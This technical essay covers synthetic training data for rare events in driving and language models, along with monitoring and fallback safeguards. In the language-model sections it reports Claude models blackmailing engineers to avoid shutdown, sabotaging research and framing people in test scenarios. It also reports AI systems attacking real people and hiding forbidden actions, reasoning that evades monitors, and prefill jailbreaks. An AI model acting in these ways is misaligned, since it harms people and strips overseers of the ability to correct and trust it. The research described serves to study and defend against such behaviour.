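Around 1990, the ALVINN project used counterfactual demonstrations to supply the recoveries that its human driver never showed. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau describes software that turned each camera image into 14 more, showing the view as if the van were up to 1.25 metres to one side and pointing up to 6 degrees off course.

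A steering rule supplied the new actions. It assumed that the van should head for the point on the road that the driver had been aiming for, a fixed distance ahead. If that point is 20 metres straight ahead and the shifted image puts the van one metre too far to the right, the van needs a gentle left turn with a radius of about 200 metres.

The network learned a road from about five minutes of human driving and could then steer at up to 20 miles per hour, including on stretches it had not seen. The paper gives no results without the shifted images, so it doesn't establish how much they contributed. The rule for steering back to the centre seems sound on an empty road, where the correction depends only on geometry, but it doesn't cover what to do when there is a mattress in the lane.

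The shifted images did not stop the network from learning to steer by a ditch on the right of a poorly defined dirt road. When the van drove the other way, with the ditch on its left, it swerved from side to side. Shifting an image by a metre leaves the ditch to the right of the road, so none of the 14 extra copies could have taught the network to ignore it.

The project had earlier trained its network on 1,200 computer-drawn roads, as Pomerleau (1991) describes in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. When the drawn roads were less curved than the real one, the network performed poorly at sharp bends. Pomerleau also judged that drawing multi-lane and off-road scenes would take prohibitively complex software. The project later replaced the drawn roads with real camera images that it shifted.

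### Synthesising bad driving

In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) extended the idea from single images to whole paths. They trained a policy at Waymo on about 60 days of human driving. Its input was a drawn map of the surroundings with other road users shown as boxes, so they could move the car without producing a new photograph.

ChauffeurNet took a recorded path, moved its midpoint by up to half a metre in each direction, turned the car by up to 60 degrees and fitted a smooth curve back to the original destination. The curve supplied the action, which could be a bad one because the researchers deliberately kept curves that ran into other vehicles or off the road. Those curves gave the policy examples of collisions, which the human recordings did not contain.

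Separate penalties marked those outcomes as bad. The one for collisions was

$$\frac{1}{WH}\sum_{x,y} B_k(x,y)\,O_k(x,y),$$

where $W$ and $H$ are the width and height of the map in pixels, $B_k(x,y)$ is the policy's predicted probability that its own car will cover a given pixel at step $k$, and $O_k(x,y)$ is 1 if another road user is there and 0 otherwise. A similar penalty covered leaving the road. Neither needs a correct action to copy, so they resemble a reward, but the policy can learn from them without any trial and error in a simulator.

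When a synthetic path ends in a collision, the imitation loss trains the policy to follow the path, while the collision penalty trains it to avoid the path. Bansal and colleagues addressed this conflict with *imitation dropout*, which switches off the imitation loss on a random half of the examples.

They tested five versions in closed-loop simulation, with 20 variations of each of three situations:

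- **A parked car on a narrow street.** The version with imitation dropout collided in 10% of cases, some of which may have been unavoidable at the speeds tested. All the others collided about half the time, including one that had the synthetic paths and both penalties at full strength.
- **Starting off-centre before a bend.** Plain cloning never recovered. Adding synthetic paths fixed the slower half of the cases, and the two versions that also reduced the role of imitation recovered every time.
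- **A slower car ahead.** Halving the weight of imitation worked better here than dropout, which made the policy so keen to overtake that it twice grazed the edge of the road.

With 20 cases per situation, small differences mean little, but the recovery result is clear. The model learned something about recovery from the synthetic paths that it had not learned from 60 days of good driving. Open-loop evaluation would not have shown this, because plain cloning predicted the human driver's path more accurately than the best version did.

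Bansal and colleagues also ran the policy on a real car, where it handled stop signs and turns. They noted that it could still be too aggressive in new and rare situations, which they expected would need simulated exploration. Their edits moved only the policy's own car within the scene.

### From an ordinary recording to a near-collision

Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026), in *CriticalScenes*, change what another vehicle does. Their method turns an uneventful recording into an imminent crash, with camera images and a way out:

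1. Rebuild the recorded scene in three dimensions, with each vehicle as a separate object that software can move.
2. Choose a point that the recording car will reach in 5 to 15 seconds. Choose another vehicle that the original cameras saw from enough angles to redraw it convincingly.
3. Use a path planner called Hybrid A* to find a drivable route for that vehicle to the chosen point, timed so that both cars arrive together. The original driver's path now leads to a collision. If no route exists, the vehicle can stand in the way instead.
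4. Use the same planner to find a path around the threat and back to the route, or have the car brake along its original path. Discard the scene if neither works.
5. Render what each camera would have seen, repair the images with a second model, and remove faulty scenes, partly by eye.

An optimiser therefore supplies the action. Unlike in most adversarial training, the threatening vehicle's behaviour doesn't depend on the policy's weaknesses, and the policy learns from the optimiser's action instead of a reward.

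Theocharous and colleagues made 188 usable near-collisions from 53 recorded scenes. Rebuilding a scene took about an hour, but each further near-collision in it took under three minutes. They fine-tuned two existing planners, UniAD and SparseDrive, on 100 of the near-collisions mixed with 100 ordinary scenes. They then ran each planner 2,000 times in NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop benchmark that uses different rendering software.

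SparseDrive chooses among 18 template paths, none of which came from an emergency. The researchers added nine from the evasive manoeuvres. In the table, open-loop error is the distance from the planned evasive path after three seconds, measured on 20 generated scenes kept out of training. The other columns show closed-loop collision rates.

| Planner | Open-loop error | Head-on | Stationary obstacle | From the side | All |
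|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, original | 16.77 m | 90.2% | 33.1% | 76.8% | 66.7% |
| UniAD, fine-tuned | 1.99 m | 94.0% | 23.1% | 78.4% | 65.2% |
| SparseDrive, original | 1.97 m | 69.0% | 56.3% | 32.8% | 52.7% |
| SparseDrive, extra templates only | not reported | 74.0% | 61.0% | 36.0% | 57.0% |
| SparseDrive, extra templates and fine-tuned | 2.39 m | 50.6% | 19.7% | 14.4% | 28.2% |

SparseDrive's collisions fell by almost half even though its open-loop error rose, while UniAD crashed nearly as often as before even though its open-loop error fell by 88%. Theocharous and colleagues suggest that the templates gave SparseDrive ready-made evasive manoeuvres to choose from, whereas UniAD had to build them by adjusting its existing parameters. They did not test this hypothesis. The templates cannot be the whole explanation, because on their own they made SparseDrive worse.

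UniAD's large open-loop gain may also have had little to do with evasion. Before fine-tuning, its error was already 7.18 metres after one second, about as far as a car travels in a second at 26 km/h. Missing a swerve would not produce an error that large so early, so the planner was probably failing on these scenes in some more basic way, and fine-tuning may mostly have corrected that. Covariate shift is another possible reason, because the training images follow a car that is evading correctly, and a planner that reacts late soon reaches positions that none of those images show.

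SparseDrive's result also needs some caution. Its performance peaked after two of the five rounds of fine-tuning, and the researchers reported that version. They describe no closed-loop test other than NeuroNCAP, so they probably used that benchmark to choose the version, which would inflate the result. They did not fine-tune the enlarged planner on ordinary scenes alone, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the near-collisions. The planner's open-loop error on ordinary driving rose from 0.95 to 1.62 metres. The training scenes and the benchmark both come from the public nuScenes dataset and feature cars on a collision course, so the 28% collision rate is good evidence that the method teaches evasion of vehicles but doesn't show whether it helps with other hazards.

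### Generated worlds

A generative simulator can render things that were never in the recorded scene. The Waymo World Model (Waymo, 2026) builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar (laser distance) readings as well as camera images. Engineers can control the simulation by driving differently from the recording, rearranging the road and its users, or describing a change in words. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac, an elephant and a car with furniture balanced on its roof.

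This is an advance over searching a fleet's own logs. Even if no recorded driver in the running example met a mattress, an engineer could still request a simulated one, because the model's training data would include mattresses in other people's videos. Waymo's model can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation of all the sensors on a Waymo car, so a stranger's recording of a real accident could become a test.

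Waymo claims that the model stays realistic when the simulated car leaves the recorded route, where methods that only reconstruct a scene break down. It also claims that a more efficient version can run long simulations, and that simulated practice prepares its cars for rare events. The announcement supports these claims with demonstrations, but gives no measurements of how closely the simulated sensors or physics match reality, or of how much training in the model reduces errors on the road. Waymo's crash statistics can't supply these measurements because they describe the whole system and don't isolate the simulator's contribution.

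The World Model also does not supply the right action. It shows what the car would see after turning left or braking, but something else has to judge the result. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), an automated critic checks tens of billions of simulated miles for undesirable driving, and simulation in which traffic reacts to the car makes reinforcement learning possible. How well the policy learns to drive near an elephant therefore depends on whether the critic judges such driving correctly. Waymo has not published error rates for the critic.

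### Bad beginnings in language models

A language model can also go off course, for example by starting to answer a harmful request because an attacker supplied the first few words or because sampling happened to produce them. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) found that safety training mostly changes the opening words of an answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96% of its replies to a set of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize", but when an answer had already begun without a refusal, it behaved much like a model without safety training.

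They trace this to the data. People writing example answers would never begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway, so the demonstrations contain no such recoveries. Reinforcement learning rarely supplies them either, because a model that always opens with a refusal hardly ever starts a harmful answer that it would need to recover from.

Qi and colleagues made the missing examples by joining the start of a harmful answer to a refusal. If $x$ is a harmful request, $h_{\le k}$ the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer and $r$ a refusal, the new objective is

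$$\min_\theta\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big].$$

The second term trains the model to keep giving its original answers $y'$ to ordinary requests $x'$. Half the time $k$ was zero, and otherwise it was a random number up to 100. The weight $\alpha$ was 0.2. The method is still maximum-likelihood training, and a rule supplies the action, as it did for ALVINN. The rule is that the model should stop and refuse, whatever it has written so far.

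Retraining the model on only 256 such examples cut the rate at which it went on to produce harmful content from 42% to 3% when five tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, and from 57% to 4.5% with 40 tokens. The training also helped against attacks that don't supply the opening words. The success rate of one such attack, which searches automatically for text that defeats refusals, fell from 66% to 19% on one benchmark. On ordinary requests, the model's score against a reference model fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

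Later work found limits to the method and extended it. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, report that the protection fades as the harmful beginning gets longer. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, attribute shallow safety training to a weaker training signal at later positions. They penalised tokens that the model from before safety training still favours, which cut the success of attacks by 48–98%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training on preferences in stages suppressed the text between the 20th and 100th tokens of an unsafe answer 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training did.

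Refusing is easy to specify, but many situations need a more specific response. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, therefore replaced the written answer with a reward. They worked with models that reason in text before answering, and began that reasoning with a misleading opening written by another model. The opening leaned towards helping when the request was harmful and towards refusing when it was harmless. The model being trained then wrote the rest of the reasoning itself, and the reward depended only on its final answer.

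An 8-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning with flawed beginnings gave safe answers after such beginnings 98.7% of the time, compared with 79.2% after the same training without them. On disguised harmful requests with no planted reasoning, the share of safe answers rose from 72.9% to 88.8%. The model also became more helpful with harmless requests that sound dangerous. These last two results are better evidence of transfer than success on the planted beginnings alone.

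Peng and colleagues found that the model did worse when every safety prompt started with flawed reasoning than when only some did, because it no longer learned how to begin well by itself. Bansal and colleagues similarly limited the influence of synthetic paths by giving them a tenth of the weight of real ones. Peng and colleagues also found that starting the model with good reasoning worked less well than giving it no starting reasoning, since the model could get its reward by following what it was given.

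The gains can be much smaller when the right continuation is harder to find. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025), training on flawed solutions raised accuracy from 19% to 24% on problems with a misleading start. Accuracy on normal problems stayed at 41%.

### Inherited gaps, wrong answers and false physics

A generator that learned only from the company's million trips has the same missing mass as the policy. It can recombine what it has seen, such as by putting a familiar obstacle on an unfamiliar road, but it cannot learn that mattresses fall off trucks from trips in which none did. New information has to come from outside the recordings. Pomerleau got it from geometry, Theocharous and colleagues from a planner that accounts for how cars can move, and Waymo from other people's videos and its engineers' requests. Each of these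 sources also has gaps. For example, the drawn roads had no sharp bends.

Mistakes in the invented action may do more damage than gaps. The fleet in the running example meets 3,700 unrecorded hazards a week, and if it already handles nine in ten of them, it fails 370 times. Suppose a generator covers half of these encounters, the policy learns every invented action perfectly, and 2% of those actions are wrong. Failures fall to

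$$1{,}850\times 0.10 + 1{,}850\times 0.02 = 222$$

a week. If 15% of the invented actions are wrong, failures *rise* to about 460. The break-even point is the policy's existing failure rate of 10%, so the better a policy already is, the more accurate its synthetic teacher has to be.

A demonstrated action may look reasonable and still be wrong. Hybrid A* finds paths that a car's steering could follow, but Theocharous and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't model the vehicle's full dynamics. Their evasive swerves begin about 25 metres before the conflict. At 50 km/h, moving three metres sideways in that distance takes a sideways acceleration of about 3.7 m/s², which tyres can supply on a dry road but not on ice. At 100 km/h it takes about 15 m/s², more than an ordinary car can manage on any road. A policy that learned the swerve at low speed and applied it on a motorway would lose control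 of the car.

Simulator errors can distort what the policy learns in other ways. Redrawn vehicles sometimes have smeared or missing parts, and a policy could learn to treat the smear as the sign of danger. Testing SparseDrive with different rendering software was a good check against this. Reinforcement learning adds the risk that a policy will learn to exploit the simulator's errors. A learned simulator has no built-in rule that a lorry must continue to exist. If driving towards a lorry sometimes makes it fade from the picture, the policy gets its reward for progress and learns to drive at lorries.

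### Evidence of transfer to real events

None of these driving projects has published a test of whether invented demonstrations of a rare event improve a policy's response to the real one. The company in the example could run one, because it has real recordings of 6,320 kinds of hazard. It could remove 500 of those kinds from all its training data. A team that doesn't know which kinds were removed would then invent hazards in its usual way. The company would train one policy on the remaining recordings and another on the same recordings plus the invented demonstrations, then compare the two policies on the 500 removed kinds.

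About 430 independent cases per policy give an 80% chance of telling a 10% failure rate from a 5% one, so 500 kinds of hazard would be enough. The policies should be compared in closed-loop simulations rebuilt from the real recordings, with a sample of the events staged on a test track to check the simulator. If hazards have a long tail, the test would still be somewhat too easy, because the hidden kinds would tend to be more common than the truly missing ones and easier for the team to think of.

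Road trials could show which policy handles the missing hazards better as a whole. If each policy ran on half the fleet, the vehicles would have the roughly 860 encounters needed in less than two days, provided the company could find them in its logs. But for a group of deadly hazards with a combined chance of one in ten million per trip, the same comparison would take about 165 years.

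## What protects a deployed system when training has missed the situation?

However well a company chooses its data, its fleet will meet situations that no recording, simulation or invented scene covered. The policy may still act well in them if something it learned elsewhere carries over. If nothing does, something outside the policy has to provide protection while the car is driving.

### Learning the reason for an action

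One recorded action usually fits several rules. A driver who waits for a construction worker holding a stop sign may be following "stop briefly at stop signs" or "wait until the person directing traffic lets you go". If the worker in the recording turned the sign around after two seconds, both rules predict what the driver did. The rules predict different actions when the worker holds traffic for five minutes, but without such a case in the data, the log loss is the same for both. A written reason attached to the recording would show which rule the driver was following.

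Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested the value of reasons in language models in *Teaching Claude Why*. Some of Anthropic's earlier Claude models had blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. The researchers attribute this mainly to a gap in the safety training, which at the time consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, whereas in the scenarios the model acted on its own and used software tools. They think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on what it learned from raw text, including science fiction about badly behaved AIs. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when a scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

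They then fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on several datasets. The table shows how often it took the unethical option, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Training data | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the tests, with good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with responses that discuss the model's values | about 30 million | 3% |
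| A larger version of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In each of the first dataset's roughly 10,000 examples, the model turned down a temptation much like those in the tests, but training on them made only a modest difference. Responses that also gave ethical reasons worked far better. In the advice dataset, a person faces the dilemma and the model only advises, so no example shows the model resisting temptation. Training on it still worked as well as training on the largest set of near-test examples, with about a twenty-eighth of the text.

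Claude had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without this rewriting, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no added training, so the subject of the advice was not enough by itself.

Training on near-test examples also failed to reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, while the advice-trained model had the best overall score on an older version of those audits. A developer who trains on cases like those in a test gets a better score but can no longer use that test to detect the misbehaviour that remains.

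Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't written to be about blackmail. The improvement in alignment from such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. Most of these experiments used the same likelihood objective as behaviour cloning, and the gains came from changing the content of the text. Maximum likelihood therefore does not by itself stop a model from acting well in situations missing from its data.

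In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), another group at Anthropic, found direct evidence that demonstrations do not determine the underlying rule. They trained two models on documents discussing different specifications of how a model should behave, then gave both the same alignment fine-tuning. The two models generalised to different values.

More recent experience at the company is less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote in December that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other systems had directed cyber exploits at real people and tried to cover up forbidden actions. This is compatible with the earlier experiments, which show that the benefits of good data can carry over from chats to one family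 of tests in older models. Lindsey describes what often happens across the full range of a newer model's behaviour.

Some evidence suggests that training can still correct known faults. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training methods for ten such faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark, in audits with longer conversations and on larger models. But researchers had already named all ten faults and built tests for them, which they can't do for an event nobody has thought of.

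### A driving model that explains itself

NVIDIA has tried the same idea for driving. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model that writes a short explanation before it plans a path, for example that it is moving right to avoid construction barriers. The project drew on 80,000 hours of driving in 25 countries. People and automatic tools wrote explanations for 700,000 video clips. Each explanation had to link a visible cause to a specific decision, so a vague remark such as "be cautious" did not qualify.

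On ordinary recordings, training with explanations brought the predicted path 4.8% closer to the human driver's than training on paths alone. On difficult recordings, it reduced the average distance by 12%, from 0.994 metres to 0.868. We would expect a larger gain on difficult scenes if explanations help where examples are few. However, this measure uses only the closest of six predicted paths, so it doesn't show whether the car would choose that path.

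NVIDIA also ran the model in closed-loop simulation on 75 difficult scenes of 20 seconds each. The car left the road in 11% of them, compared with 17% without explanations. It came too close to another road user in 3% instead of 4%, a difference of about one scene. The average distance between incidents rose from 0.38 to 0.50 km, but it hardly changed (0.86 and 0.87 km) when the researchers left out close encounters that the car had not caused. To avoid relying on distorted images, they also excluded incidents in which the car had strayed more than four metres from the recorded path, which may have removed some of the worst errors.

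A good explanation does not guarantee a matching action. When NVIDIA used reinforcement learning to reward only the quality of the explanations, the average grade for explanations rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the score for consistency between explanations and plans fell from 0.62 to 0.53. Adding a reward for consistency raised that score to 0.85. A further reward for safety reduced the rate of close encounters to 3.7%, from 6.9% before any reinforcement learning.

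The explanations can also be wrong. In one scene with construction barriers, the model trained on demonstrations with reasons described normal traffic on a wet road and mentioned no obstacle. After reinforcement learning, it identified the construction area and planned to steer around the barriers.

The difficult scenes came from places not in the training data, which makes the test fairer. But they were recorded in the same collection effort, so the results apply only to the kinds of uncommon event that someone recorded.

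### Noticing that a situation is unfamiliar

A policy that cannot work out the right action might still detect that it is out of its depth. The simplest signal is its own uncertainty, such as when its most probable action has a probability of only 40%. Developers can also train several networks from different random starting points and measure how much they disagree. Or they can compare the network's internal activations $z$ with those it had during training, using a distance such as

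$$\sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)},$$

where $\mu$ is the average training activation and $\Sigma$ describes how the training activations varied. The distance is large when $z$ differs from the average in a direction in which the training examples hardly varied. Whichever signal the developers choose, the car raises an alarm when it crosses a threshold.

The threshold has to balance missed hazards against false alarms. The fleet in the running example makes a million trips a week, meets 3,700 unrecorded hazards and fails on 370 of them. Suppose the detector flags a share $h$ of those hazards and a share $f$ of all other trips. The car stops at every alarm, and a stop causes harm with probability $q$. The weekly number of failures is then

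$$370\,(1-h) + \big(3{,}700\,h + 996{,}300\,f\big)\,q.$$

With $h$ at 90% and $f$ at 1%, there are about 13,300 alarms a week, and three-quarters of them are false. If one stop in 200 causes harm, failures fall from 370 to about 103. If one stop in 20 causes harm, failures rise to about 700. The detector reduces failures only if fewer than 2.5% of stops cause harm.

The company can measure $f$ from a few thousand ordinary trips. It cannot measure $h$ directly because it has no recordings of the relevant hazards. The best substitute is to leave some known kinds of hazard out of training and count how many the detector flags.

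The calculation also assumes that the detector flags hazards equally well whether the policy gets them right or wrong. It may well do worse on those the policy gets wrong, because a network can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar input. For example, a policy might choose between braking and driving on by computing the log-odds of driving on as a weighted sum of features of the scene. If the sum is 2 in a familiar scene, the probability of driving on is 88%. In an unfamiliar scene where the same features are three times as strong, the sum is 6 and the probability is 99.75%. The policy is more confident further from its training data, and the log loss never penalised this because no recording came from such scenes.

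Using several networks helps if they extrapolate differently, but they may share a mistake because they all learned from the same recordings. If the detector flags only half of the 370 hazards that the policy gets wrong, the number of alarms stays the same, and one stop in 200 causes harm, about 250 failures a week remain.

Other dangerous scenes look familiar. A closed motorway lane can look much like an empty one once the car is past the cones. The junction with the parked van is also an everyday view, and the cloned policy assigns a 95% probability to going, so no measure of unfamiliarity would raise an alarm there.

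### Stopping or asking for help

An alarm is useful only if the car has something safer to do. On a quiet street, it can usually slow down and pull over. On a motorway with no hard shoulder, stopping puts it in the path of fast traffic. Stopping on a level crossing is worse than almost any way of driving off it, and a car that halts in front of a fire engine may endanger other people. The safe fallback therefore depends on a situation the car has failed to understand.

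Asking a person for help avoids some of this, but it takes time. At 100 km/h a car covers about 28 metres a second, so if a remote operator needs ten seconds to look at the cameras and reply, the car travels about 280 metres before it gets an answer. The operator can help with a blocked road or a confusing junction, where the car can wait, but if a mattress falls off the truck in front, the car has to react before the operator can reply.

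Copies of one policy also tend to request help at the same time. The 13,300 alarms a week come to about 79 an hour. If each takes an operator two minutes, fewer than three operators are busy on average. But if a power cut turns off traffic lights and 5,000 cars request help at once, 20 operators would need more than eight hours to answer them all, and the waiting cars would block the junctions.

Stopping is usually easier for software agents, because an agent about to delete a database can wait until a person approves. But stopping halfway can do harm, such as when an agent has moved half of a company's records to a new system and switched off the old one. And people who approve hundreds of harmless requests a day may stop reading them carefully.

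### Checking each plan independently

A second system can check the plan itself rather than whether the situation is familiar. In Waymo's cars, a separate system checks every path the main system generates against physical limits and traffic laws, and intervenes if the path breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo argues that a single network that turns camera images into steering is hard to inspect, so the company does not want to rely on one alone.

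A check of this kind can work in situations that nobody demonstrated. It doesn't need to know what a mattress is to calculate that the planned path runs into a solid object. How much it helps depends on how often it fails together with the policy:

$$P(\text{bad plan carried out}) = P(\text{bad plan}) \times P(\text{check approves} \mid \text{bad plan}).$$

If the check in the running example approves 5% of bad plans, whatever made them bad, the 370 weekly failures fall to about 19. But suppose half of the bad plans come from a perception error that the check also makes, perhaps because both systems use the same sensors or were trained on the same recordings. The check then approves all of those and 5% of the rest, so about 194 failures remain. Separate software is therefore not enough to make the two systems' errors independent. Waymo's validation layer also uses AI, including reinforcement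 learning techniques, so it may have gaps of its own.

Some bad plans break none of the limits. A path down an empty closed lane is physically easy to follow and may lead to no predicted collision, so the check can reject it only if it detects the closure. Strict limits can also block good plans. When a fallen tree covers one side of the road, the sensible path may cross a solid line. After a veto, the system still has to find a safe fallback.

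Developers should also train the policy with the check in place, for the same reason as with Geiger and Straehle's safety layer.

For language-model agents, the equivalent check is often a second system that reads the agent's outputs and written reasoning. Lindsey reports that this kind of monitoring is becoming harder. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's team therefore works on monitors that inspect a model's internal activations. Anthropic already runs some in production, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

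### The record of a large fleet

Waymo has driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver, so its record is the best available evidence of how rare events turn up at scale. Its system combines imitation learning from recordings with reinforcement learning, simulation, detailed maps, lidar and radar, and the validation layer. Neither its low crash rate nor its failures can therefore be attributed to maximum-likelihood training alone.

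According to Waymo's figures through June 2026, its cars were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. They had 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86% fewer involving cyclists. The largest difference was at junctions, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with 404 expected at the human rate. Front-to-rear collisions were lower by only about half, at 88 compared with an expected 169. These counts include crashes that other drivers caused.

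The company compiles these figures itself, but from crash reports it must file with the federal regulator. Quartz adds that the research behind them, done partly with the reinsurer Swiss Re, has been peer reviewed. The human benchmark for injuries accounts for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%.

Over the same period, the fleet has kept meeting situations that it handles badly. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) described this in August, when the company was expanding to 15 American cities. The table lists recalls over four kinds of failure. (A recall here normally means a software update for the whole fleet.)

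| Recall | What the cars did | Vehicles | State of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Passed stopped school buses | 2,895 in the later federal query | Most reported incidents came after the update |
| June 2026 | Passed ramp-closure signs and entered freeway construction zones | Nearly 4,000 | A related failure led to another recall in November |
| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving | 4,488 | No final fix by late November |
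| November 2026 | Did not stay stopped for police hand signals | 4,488 | Update finished on 6 November |

The school-bus problem has lasted longest. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* describes how Waymo's cars drove past school buses with flashing red lights and extended stop arms in Atlanta and Austin. Waymo said its corrective software was on every car by 17 November 2025. On 6 November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began examining whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after that date. These incidents show that the update did not eliminate the failure, but they don't prove that it became more frequent per mile, because the fleet was growing.

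A stopped school bus is also a poor example of missing mass. Waymo had known about the problem for about a year, long enough to collect or simulate many examples. If the cars still pass stopped buses, a shortage of examples probably isn't the whole explanation. The update may have covered some arrangements of bus, road and traffic but not others.

The construction-zone failures recurred in a similar way. In June, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reported a recall after cars had driven past closed ramps, and CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes several such incidents. In November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that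 the department acted because three cars had driven into construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions and another had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic. The department called the robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety".

Waymo filed both of its November recalls on the 19th. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, gives the number of vehicles as 4,488, the entire fleet. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, counts 11 entries into closed lanes. It isn't clear how many came after the June recall, so they don't prove that the June fix failed, but it clearly did not fully resolve the problem.

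The 11 entries caused no collisions or injuries, so they don't appear in Waymo's crash statistics, which in any case use human benchmarks that exclude freeways. Eleven events without an injury are also too few to show that such entries are safe. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, they are consistent with a chance of injury as high as 24% per entry. A fleet can be much safer than human drivers on average and still be dangerous in one kind of situation.

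The recall over hand signals followed a collision. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a car had followed an officer's directions, but then something briefly hid the officer from view. Three months earlier, Waymo had used an officer's hand signals as its example of a scene that vision-language models help a car to understand. The reason for stopping matters in such a case, because a driver who stops because an officer is controlling the junction keeps waiting when a passing lorry hides the officer, whereas one who has only learned to stop for a raised hand may set off. The accounts of the recall do not establish whether the software made this kind of mistake.

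After the California ban, Waymo stopped using freeways across the United States, which immediately kept its cars away from the closed freeway lanes they had been misreading. This required neither retraining the policy nor knowing why the cars had misread the closures. If a fifth of the unrecorded hazards in the running example arose on freeways, the same decision would prevent about 740 encounters a week for that fleet. This safeguard works only for hazards confined to places the company can avoid. It would not work for school buses, which stop on the ordinary streets where nearly every trip begins.
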